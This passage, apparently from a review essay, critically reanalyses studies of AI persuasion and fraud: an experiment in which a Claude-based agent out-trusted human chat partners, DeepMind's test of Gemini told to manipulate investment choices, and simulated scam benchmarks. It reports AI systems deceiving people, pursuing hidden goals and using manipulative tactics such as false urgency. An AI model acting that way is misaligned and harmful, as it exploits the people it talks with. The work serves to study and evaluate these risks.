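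These scams are hard to test because the request comes late. Researchers can't ask people to sort honest messages from fraudulent ones, because the early messages contain nothing fraudulent. If they stage the scam instead, someone has to talk with each participant for a week to get a single yes or no per person. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, call such scams extremely challenging to investigate at scale. They built a system in which a language model talks to the scammers, which can show how scammers behave but not how people respond to them.

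### Two partners for seven days

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) tested people's responses directly. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people. In fact, one of the two was an AI agent, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 but ran the experiment in early 2025, according to Greenberg's *WIRED* article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026).

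The participants came from the first author's university community in India and affiliated networks. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 withdrew. The 22 who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. They chatted on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners for seven days. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, but each had its own profile and topics. To protect participants, the researchers allowed only text and kept the conversations platonic, so the study tested friendship rather than romance.

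On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform. Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted each partner, before the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI.

Every participant dealt with both partners. This paired design is efficient because a person who trusts everyone raises both partners' scores equally, without distorting the comparison. Even so, the 44 yes-or-no answers required at least 77 hours of chatting.

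### How much did people trust each partner?

The researchers took statements from three questionnaires, adapted some of them, and had participants rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used the emotional trust and reliability subscales of the Specific Interpersonal Trust Scale. The Virtual Environment Interpersonal Trust Scale covers trust in online communication, and the Connection During Conversations Scale covers how close people felt. The overall trust score is the average of these scores.

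| Measure | Example, in short | Standardised difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | I could confide in this partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
| Connection | The chats made me feel less lonely | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | This partner would keep promises | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| **Overall** | | **0.64** | **0.007** |

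All five differences favour the AI. The conference paper labels the effect sizes r, which usually means a correlation, but they match the average difference between the partners divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, the overall value of 0.64 means that about 16 of the 22 people (74%) trusted the AI more than the human.

Greenberg gives the average scores as 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. Combined with the effect size, these scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.80 points for the difference. So the AI probably earned more trust in this experiment, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

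The results for the separate scales are less certain. With four scales, a strict correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the result for emotional trust remains significant. The gap between 0.70 and 0.40 could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the AI seemed warmer but no more reliable. A text chat also gives people few opportunities to see whether someone keeps a promise or turns up to a meeting.

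The scales also have only three or four statements each, so evidence that the full questionnaires are valid may not apply to them. Two of the three statements on emotional trust are about the partner wanting to listen. One participant called the AI partner "a very good listener", and an attentive chatbot could score well on those statements even if participants wouldn't trust it with their savings. One of the statements about trust online is about whether the opinions people express on WhatsApp are the same as those they hold in real life, rather than about the partner.

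Gressel and colleagues also write that the human partner raised trust modestly above the participants' baseline. But the baseline came from a different questionnaire, which asks about strangers, salespeople and people in general. People can be wary of salespeople and still trust someone they have just met, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much trust grew during the week. Measuring growth would require asking the same questions about the same partner early in the week and at the end.

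### Ten people against four

The paper reports that 46% of participants complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. It calls the difference significant but gives no counts and no test for it.

The counts are almost certainly 10 of 22 people for the AI and 4 of 22 for the human. Four of 22 is 18.2%. Ten of 22 is 45.45%, which becomes 46% if someone rounds it first to 45.5% and then again, whereas nine would be 41% and eleven would be 50%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

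Since the same people received both requests, McNemar's test is the right comparison. It uses only the people who complied with exactly one partner, because those who complied with both or neither don't show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, a person who complied with only one would be as likely to have complied with the AI as with the human. The exact version of the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

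That split depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. There are five possibilities:

| Complied with both | Only with the AI | Only with the human | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. If the two decisions were unrelated, the chance of that would be about 3%. The decisions probably were related, since some people install apps more readily than others, so the chance is higher than 3%, but it is still far from certain that all four complied with both. The approximate confidence interval for the 27-point difference runs from 9 to 46 points if all four did, and from −4 to 59 points if none did.

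The compliance result is therefore suggestive, but much weaker than the trust result. Gressel and colleagues could settle this point by publishing one number. If the true pattern matched the middle row of the table, a new study would need about 50 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Counting the ten people who withdrew as refusing both requests would lower the two rates to 31% and 13% but leave the p-values unchanged. The paper attributes the withdrawals to a lack of time or interest rather than to harm. People who lost interest in the chats might well have been harder to persuade, so the lower rates may be closer to a scammer's success rate among everyone who started a conversation.

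### Did the AI win because it was more trusted?

The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app and gave a different reason for trying it. According to Greenberg, the AI said it had coded its app and wanted people to try it. Some people may try a friend's work as a favour when they wouldn't bother to install a game. The researchers told Greenberg that the requests had to differ because participants might have become suspicious if both partners had asked for the same thing.

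That is a good reason to use two apps, but not to tie each app to one partner. For a random half of the participants, the AI could have recommended the puzzle app and the human the productivity app, with the apps swapped for the other half. Any general advantage of one request would then have cancelled out. Without that swap, a difference of six people could come from the partner, the app or the reason given for installing it.

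Participants also wrote more to the AI than to the human partner, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but those percentages amount to between 2.3 and four times as many. Gressel and colleagues take the difference as a sign of greater interest, and Greenberg reports that they see it as evidence that people preferred the AI. It may also reflect which partner wrote more often, since people usually answer the messages they get. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their regular work, while an AI can give every participant as much attention as they want.

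A limit on the number of messages would have helped to show whether trust came from better messages or simply from more of them. That distinction matters for judging whether the AI is more persuasive, though it makes no difference to a fraudster.

The AI had the higher average on both trust and compliance, but the paper doesn't report whether the participants who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed that partner's app. Participants also answered the trust questions after the request, which might have affected their answers. Someone who had just installed an app might rate the partner as more trustworthy to justify installing it, while someone who found the request odd might lower their rating.

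To show that a week of conversation made people easier to exploit, the researchers would also need a control group that received the request on the first day.

Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants an unusual reason to trust them. An app recommended by someone from a university study seems safer than one from a stranger, and some participants may have thought that installing it was part of the study. In *Hello, It's Me*, too, people went along with a voice they found odd because they trusted the interviewers. Trust in the study team doesn't explain why the AI did better than the human, since both were introduced the same way, but it makes 46% a poor estimate of how many people would install an app for an unknown contact.

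### The researchers' replies

Gressel and colleagues describe their results as an initial demonstration in a small sample. They argue that university participants probably know more about digital technology than most scam targets, so more vulnerable people might be at greater risk. That may be true, but people who trust universities less or are less interested in new apps might have complied less often.

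The human partners had six hours of training over two days and used feedback from a pilot study. The researchers point out that these partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people forced to do this work, so their results probably understate what a criminal organisation can achieve. An AI that beat briefly trained university staff might only equal experienced scammers, or do worse.

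The researchers also accept that the compulsory daily chats prevented them from measuring how many people would have stopped replying in the first few days, although participants often chatted for longer than required. They justify the short duration by saying that the conversation stage of a real scam often only has to build enough trust for a handover to a more senior scammer. They don't equate installing the app with investing money. Installing it cost nothing, and they write that the 46% reflects "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss".

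### Who knew that one partner was an AI?

Only one participant concluded unaided that a partner was an AI, according to Greenberg. Some others had doubts, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it.

Gressel and colleagues explain this mainly by hindsight bias, saying that once people knew an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had previously overlooked. Hindsight bias can explain why the answer seemed obvious afterwards, but not why people got it right. If the two partners had been indistinguishable, about 11 people would have guessed correctly. The participants must have noticed real differences during the week, even if they hadn't seen them as signs of AI.

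The question after the reveal was also much easier than the one people face in ordinary life, because participants knew that exactly one partner was an AI and could compare the two. For a choice between two options, d′ is √2 times the z-value of the proportion correct, which here gives 1.41 × 1.34, or about 1.9. With only 22 answers, the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0.8 to 2.8. Even the lower figure suggests that people could tell the partners apart fairly well once they had a reason to try. During the week, they had been told that both partners were people, so a warning that one might be an AI could have changed the results considerably. However, people who recognise an AI may still like it and do what it asks.

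### Does the test resemble real scam work?

The researchers based the test partly on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so they aren't a random sample of scammers. Two researchers independently coded some of the interviews and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

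The workers described three stages, which the paper calls hook, line and sinker. First, scammers contact many people and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then build trust with the rest through daily conversation, and finally a senior scammer persuades the victim to invest. The week of chat imitates the second stage. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff handled the first two stages. The abstract gives this figure as a share of "scam labor" in general, but it comes from that division alone.

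The interviews support testing friendly text conversation, since it makes up most of the work in these scams. But interviewees said that senior staff take over once a victim's trust is secure, whereas in the experiment the partner who built the trust also made the request. Real scammers also concentrate on people who have already proved responsive and trusting. These people might comply more often than the study's participants, who weren't selected this way, but they would also be risking their own money.

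### What the press reported

In the *Accounting Today* article *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, Gaetano (2026) reports that bots got people to install "a sketchy app" 46% of the time, compared with 18% for humans trying the same thing. The app was harmless, and the humans were recommending a different one. In an earlier version of the headline, bots were 2.5 times more effective. That is the ratio of the 10 people who complied with bots to the 4 who complied with humans, but if two people complied with both, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.7.

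In the *Vice* article *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, Prada (2026) calls the human partner a scammer, but the study included no real scammers, and nobody lost money or was asked to invest any. Prada also attributes the AI's success partly to remembering people's details, although the AI once forgot a participant's name and apologised.

Greenberg's article is more careful. Its headline is about trust rather than scams, and Greenberg calls the download "only a loose proxy for a fraudulent investment". But he writes that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, while the paper describes university staff with two days of training. An accurate summary is that after a week of platonic chat, people trusted an AI more than a briefly trained human, and more of them installed the app the AI recommended.

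### Has anyone repeated the study?

There seems to be no replication yet. The closest recent work is *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026), a study of the cost of AI romance scams published on 3 December. It reports that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour, while the safety features of the most advanced models remained effective. The study ran the scams in a synthetic online environment, so it can't confirm that people trust an AI more than a human.

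The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly, because Anthropic told Greenberg that the Claude model it used is no longer available. Anthropic also said that the results don't reflect its current safeguards. It now tests its models on simulated romance scams before each launch, and says that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout the conversation in 97% of cases. Gressel and colleagues reply that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, rather than the friendly conversation they tested. A new experiment would need a different model, but verified researchers can ask for the original code, which would let them keep the rest of the agent the same.

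## Can a model manipulate people's financial decisions?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something closer to a fraudulent investment than installing a free app, which ten people did after a week of chat. They measured whether their chatbot with a hidden goal changed how people divided money between two funds, and whether those people then risked a small bonus. The study had 10,101 participants and also covered health and public policy.

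### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The study defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Fraud always involves deception, so by these definitions all fraud is manipulation. But manipulation doesn't require a lie. For example, a salesperson can make a customer feel guilty for hesitating without saying anything false.

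Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it disregards people's right to decide for themselves. Successful manipulation does further harm if the result is against the person's interests. The researchers therefore measure both propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and actions change after talking to it. Their measure of efficacy includes changes caused by honest arguments as well as manipulative ones.

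### The investment task

The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (finance, health or public policy) and country (the United States, the United Kingdom or India). For the finance experiments, they recruited 3,309 people through crowd-working platforms and told them they were trying out an AI-driven investment platform.

Participants first divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between two invented funds, aiming for the highest profit over five years. In the American and British versions, the safer fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more. Each participant then went through one of three conditions, assigned at random:

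- **Told to manipulate:** a chat with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one of the funds and to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only:** a chat with the same model and the same kind of goal, but with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Cards:** six cards with analysts' opinions, three in favour of one fund and three against the other.

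Participants then divided the money again, and the platform locked their choice. They could ask to speak to a professional adviser about using the same strategy for their own savings. Finally, they received an extra bonus of $1 or £1 and could stake some, all or none of it on their strategy. They were told that a replay of past market data would double the stake, return it unchanged or halve it, but learned in the debriefing that the replay was invented. For India, the main text gives the bonus as ₹180, but the instructions to participants give it as ₹60.

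People who already had at least half their money in the promoted fund counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the rest into it. Someone who started with 60% in the fund had to reach 80%. People who favoured the other fund at the start counted as having changed sides if they ended with most of their money in the promoted fund. The percentages below come from the paper's counts, and the odds ratios compare each kind of chat with the cards.

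| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, hidden goal only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, told to manipulate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Changed sides | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
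| Staked some of the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |

Both kinds of chat had a larger effect than the cards on changed beliefs and staked money, but not on requests for an adviser. The odds ratios make the effects look larger than the percentages do. For example, an odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened beliefs means that slightly less than three times as many people strengthened their beliefs.

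Telling the model to manipulate significantly increased only the rate of strengthened beliefs, by 7 percentage points. It might also have had a small effect on staking. The staking rate was 2.4 points higher than with the hidden goal alone (95% confidence interval about −1.6 to 6.4 points).

### What beating the cards shows

A chat with an AI changed how people divided imaginary money and, to a lesser extent, whether they risked a dollar. It is much less clear whether manipulation caused these changes, because the chat was also longer than the six cards it was compared with and let participants ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may have helped participants engage with the technical details. A chat in which the model explained both funds fairly would have been a better comparison.

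The strength of the cards also affects the odds ratios. Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, where people chose between two invented supplements. But when the model was instructed to manipulate, 59% of the health participants strengthened their belief, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio for health was only 1.04 because 58% of the people who read the health cards did the same. Those cards contained supposed reviews from users, which may have been more convincing than analysts' opinions. The cards don't fully explain the difference between finance and health, since people also changed sides more often in finance (65%) than in health (55%).

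Staking the bonus differs from complying with a fraudulent request. The chatbot argued for a fund, not for staking the bonus, and anyone who staked it was betting on their own final allocation, even if they had rejected the chatbot's advice. The stake was also a good bet for anyone who thought a gain was as likely as a loss, since a dollar with an equal chance of becoming $2 or 50 cents is worth $1.25 on average. More staking after a chat could therefore reflect manipulation, greater confidence or a better understanding of the offer.

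### Do manipulative tactics work?

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model judge every reply in the policy experiments. It looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning a group of people
- raising doubts about other sources of information
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

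The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. If replies were independent, someone who received the minimum of five would have an 84% chance of encountering at least one tactic from the chatbot with instructions, and a 37% chance from the one with only a hidden goal.

The chatbot used tactics more than three times as often when told to, but it didn't differ significantly in how often it changed people's views or persuaded them to sign a petition. People were less likely to go along with the chatbot in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs in those where it maligned a group or raised doubts about other sources.

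As with the generator that reassured only doubters, these correlations don't show which tactics work, because the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random. They also didn't correct the correlations for the number of tests.

The researchers scored tactics only in the policy experiments because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations. The study therefore can't show how often the chatbot manipulated people in the finance task, or whether a false promise of high returns would have made them invest more.

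Even for policy conversations, the validation gave mixed results. The judge correctly classified 94.8% of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. It found 93.8% of the manipulative examples, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged were manipulative. The researchers then tested it on harder replies that an earlier version had flagged. Two people labelled each one, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was only 57.3%.

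Experts also labelled a few of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that can be read like Cohen's kappa, was 0.15 between the experts and the judge and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's concept of manipulation is more stable than laypeople's. But 0.15 is very low, which suggests that even experts would struggle to say exactly where manipulation begins.

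False alarms distort the measured rate most when manipulation is rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless replies, those errors would make up about a third of the 8.8% but less than a tenth of the 30.3%. The finding that instructions greatly increased manipulation is therefore more reliable than either percentage. The actual error rate may be lower than 3%, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated dialogues where the chatbot simply helped someone decide.

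### India compared with the other countries

Across all three subjects, results from India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American results differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

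Akbulut and colleagues reasonably warn that results from one country may not hold in another. But their comparisons pool the chat and card results, so they show that Indian participants responded differently overall without showing whether the AI was more or less persuasive in India. People who are generally more willing to donate, for example, would also donate more often after reading cards. The Indian experiments also used different policies, funds and bonuses. To compare susceptibility to AI manipulation, researchers would need to measure the gap between chat and cards separately in each country.

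### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The largest persuasion experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This supports the suspicion that chat has an advantage over cards even without manipulation.

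A model told to provide facts and evidence changed opinions the most, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

A model's size mattered less than how it was trained. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. They also trained a program on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small model that anyone can download improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Fraudsters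 might therefore not need the largest models, but they would need a lot of data on successful conversations.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehoods didn't seem to cause the extra persuasion, because a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. This test was weak, since the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

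### Models against paid human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The results depended on the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, so an average difference close to zero doesn't show that the two are always equally persuasive.

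*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion towards both true and false answers. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz they chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who earned money for changing participants' answers. The study randomly assigned each persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer to each question.

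| | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader to the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader to the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Change in accuracy after arguments for the wrong answer, compared with taking the quiz alone | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

The last row is the best measure of deception, because people who took the quiz alone also got about 30% of the answers wrong. By that measure, Claude misled people about twice as often as the human persuaders did. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers, but that figure combines questions about finance with trivia and other subjects.

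Claude's lead over the humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. People who remained confident of the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. People who had the same experience with a human persuader didn't become more cautious. This caution towards Claude could make an AI less effective in a long scam, where the victim has many chances to notice a falsehood, but would matter less in a fraud that needs only one quick decision.

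The human persuaders in the quiz weren't professionals, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) recruited debating champions and professional fundraisers. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

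The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's statements that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

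The same researchers ran a test with real money, in which people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Compared with a neutral chat, a chat with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers' firm had collected money for the charity for years, but they normally work by speaking to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

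Most of these effects faded, though that would matter little to a fraudster who needs only one payment. The AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and neither persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

### Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

In the 2025 political experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and also tried training models on this information along with facts such as the participant's age and party. No method added more than 1 point.

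Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Matz and others, in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. They suggest the results may differ partly because the studies used different definitions of personalisation. Personalisation also had a large effect in Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial.

These results are compatible if personal information has different uses in a political chat and a phishing email. In the chats, it helped the model choose arguments for people who were paid to listen, and even a model without it could adapt to their replies. An email first has to get the recipient's attention, and mentioning a recent project can also make it appear to come from someone who knows them. Personal information may therefore help fraudsters more with the pretext than with the arguments that follow. None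 of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

### Does a change of attitude predict compliance?

A model's ability to change beliefs is probably connected to its ability to defraud people, because most frauds depend on a false belief, such as that an investment is safe. A model that can create that belief has achieved part of the task. In the finance experiments, the chats increased both belief change and the money people staked. In the quiz, people who believed a false argument immediately lost money. Attitudes are also much easier to measure than compliance with a staged scam.

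*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on attitudes to predict actions. In its studies, AI models asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

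These correlations are too imprecise to show that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With 15 conditions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signatures, so there was little variation to explain. And the correlations compare conditions rather than people, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

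The researchers found that the chats changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but increased signatures mainly among those who already did. Similarly, a fraudster may get more money from people who already want to invest than from people who first have to be convinced that investing is a good idea.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that also separates choosing from paying. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias.

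Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the conditions. The chatbot changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up money for it. Even so, if people kept sponsored books about as often as other books, the sponsor would have made almost three times as many real sales. Similarly, in the finance task, the chats affected which fund people preferred much more than whether they staked the bonus.

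Changes in attitude are therefore useful evidence that a model can influence people, but poor evidence of which model or tactic would work best in a fraud. The behavioural experiments are better evidence of that, but none asked people to risk more than a small bonus, and most people would think harder before sending their savings to a stranger.

### How developers test for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. A company representative told Axios that new evaluations of manipulation include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and add the measurements of propensity.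 In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the capability level as exploratory.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers manipulative abilities that people could misuse "in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm". Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches the critical level. The thresholds can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information.

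It is hard to choose a threshold for manipulation because the results depend so much on what the model is compared with. In the DeepMind study, a threshold based on odds ratios would have made the model look far more dangerous in finance than in health, partly because the finance cards used for comparison were weak. A model could also stay below a threshold set for large-scale harm and still help someone run an ordinary investment scam.

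Anthropic's simulated romance scams test whether Claude responds appropriately, which is closer to measuring propensity than efficacy. A high score is evidence that the model seldom helps with such scams, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got around its safeguards. Google's finance task, by contrast, measures how people respond to a model that is already trying to influence them, but not how often the model would agree to help a fraudster.

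## Can simulated victims stand in for people?

The DeepMind study needed 10,101 participants to test a single model. Many researchers avoid recruiting anyone by having a language model play the target. They instruct one model to act as a scammer and another to act as an ordinary person, and the two exchange messages until the target agrees, spots the scam or runs out of turns. A third model or a person then reads the transcript and records the outcome.

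Simulating victims harms nobody and costs little. Gressel and colleagues' experiment took at least 77 hours of chatting, whereas Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ran 1,200 complete scam conversations between models for about $18. Researchers can also repeat a conversation with one sentence changed, which they can't do with a person who remembers the first attempt. Nor do they have to warn a simulated victim, whereas the researchers in *SCRIPTMIND* considered real scam calls unethical and told participants that the call might be fraudulent, which made them suspicious from the start.

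### MakeMePay

OpenAI published an early version of this kind of test, MakeMePay, in 2023. One model plays a con artist, and the other plays a "mark" who has just received $100. According to Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models?*, the mark paid OpenAI's o1 about 25% of the time before the company added safety measures and 11% afterwards. With the safety measures, o1 may have refused more often, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that it became less persuasive.

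The UK AI Security Institute's version, *Make Me Pay*, lets researchers choose the mark's attitude. A "guarded" mark is instructed never to give money away, while a "generous" one is instructed to give it away as soon as possible. The same con artist could therefore get very different payment rates depending on which attitude researchers choose.

Persuasion no longer seems to be a priority in OpenAI's safety framework. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the framework's three tracked categories were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But other researchers still use MakeMePay. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses it to test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, and other models as con artists.

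### The 18,648 dialogues

Yuan and colleagues had each of their eight models play both roles against every model, including itself. They based the scenarios on case descriptions from China's Ministry of Public Security and generated about 1,865 dialogues for each of ten kinds of fraud: fake online tasks, investments, shop customer service, parcel delivery, loans, credit reports, romance, trading in online games, impersonation of acquaintances, and impersonation of officials.

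The scammer model labeled the outcome of each dialogue. Two trained annotators then read the whole dialogue, corrected the label if the text didn't support it, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim detected it | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No resolution within ten turns | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The dialogue broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

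An attempt could count as a success based only on what the simulated victim said. In one published dialogue, the victim said it would set up an account and make a small test deposit, but there was no account and no money. The example instructions for the victim may also have encouraged caution, because they described the other party as someone who "claims to be" from customer service, a hint that a real target doesn't get.

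Yuan and colleagues gave every simulated victim the same generic character. They acknowledge that their method "cannot fully capture the diversity and unpredictability of real-world human behavior" and warn against treating the success rates as estimates of how well real scams work.

### How much depends on the victim model?

The English results show how strongly the choice of victim affects the success rate:

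| Model | Success rate as scammer | Scammers' success rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 16.5% |

The rates in the two columns have standard deviations of 5.6 and 5.3 percentage points, so the choice of victim mattered about as much as the choice of scammer. The same eight scammers would look about 20 times as successful against Qwen-Max as against DeepSeek-R1. The easiest victim also changed with the language, and in Chinese it was Llama, at 11.6%.

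A few sentences of instructions can matter even more. In Squire's study, a seller offered free furniture and asked for an upfront delivery fee. Ten models each played both seller and buyer, and the buyer had one of four characters. When the model agreed to play the seller, the "cautious" buyer paid in 92% of conversations and the "guarded" one in 21%. The cautious buyer's instructions said that paying half now and half later would be reassuring enough, and the seller's instructions were to offer exactly that. The guarded buyer's instructions said that splitting the payment wouldn't help. The 92% therefore mainly reflects the models following their instructions.

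Other simulations reduce compliance. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) warned simulated employees that the sender's account might be compromised and told them to take particular care to avoid phishing.

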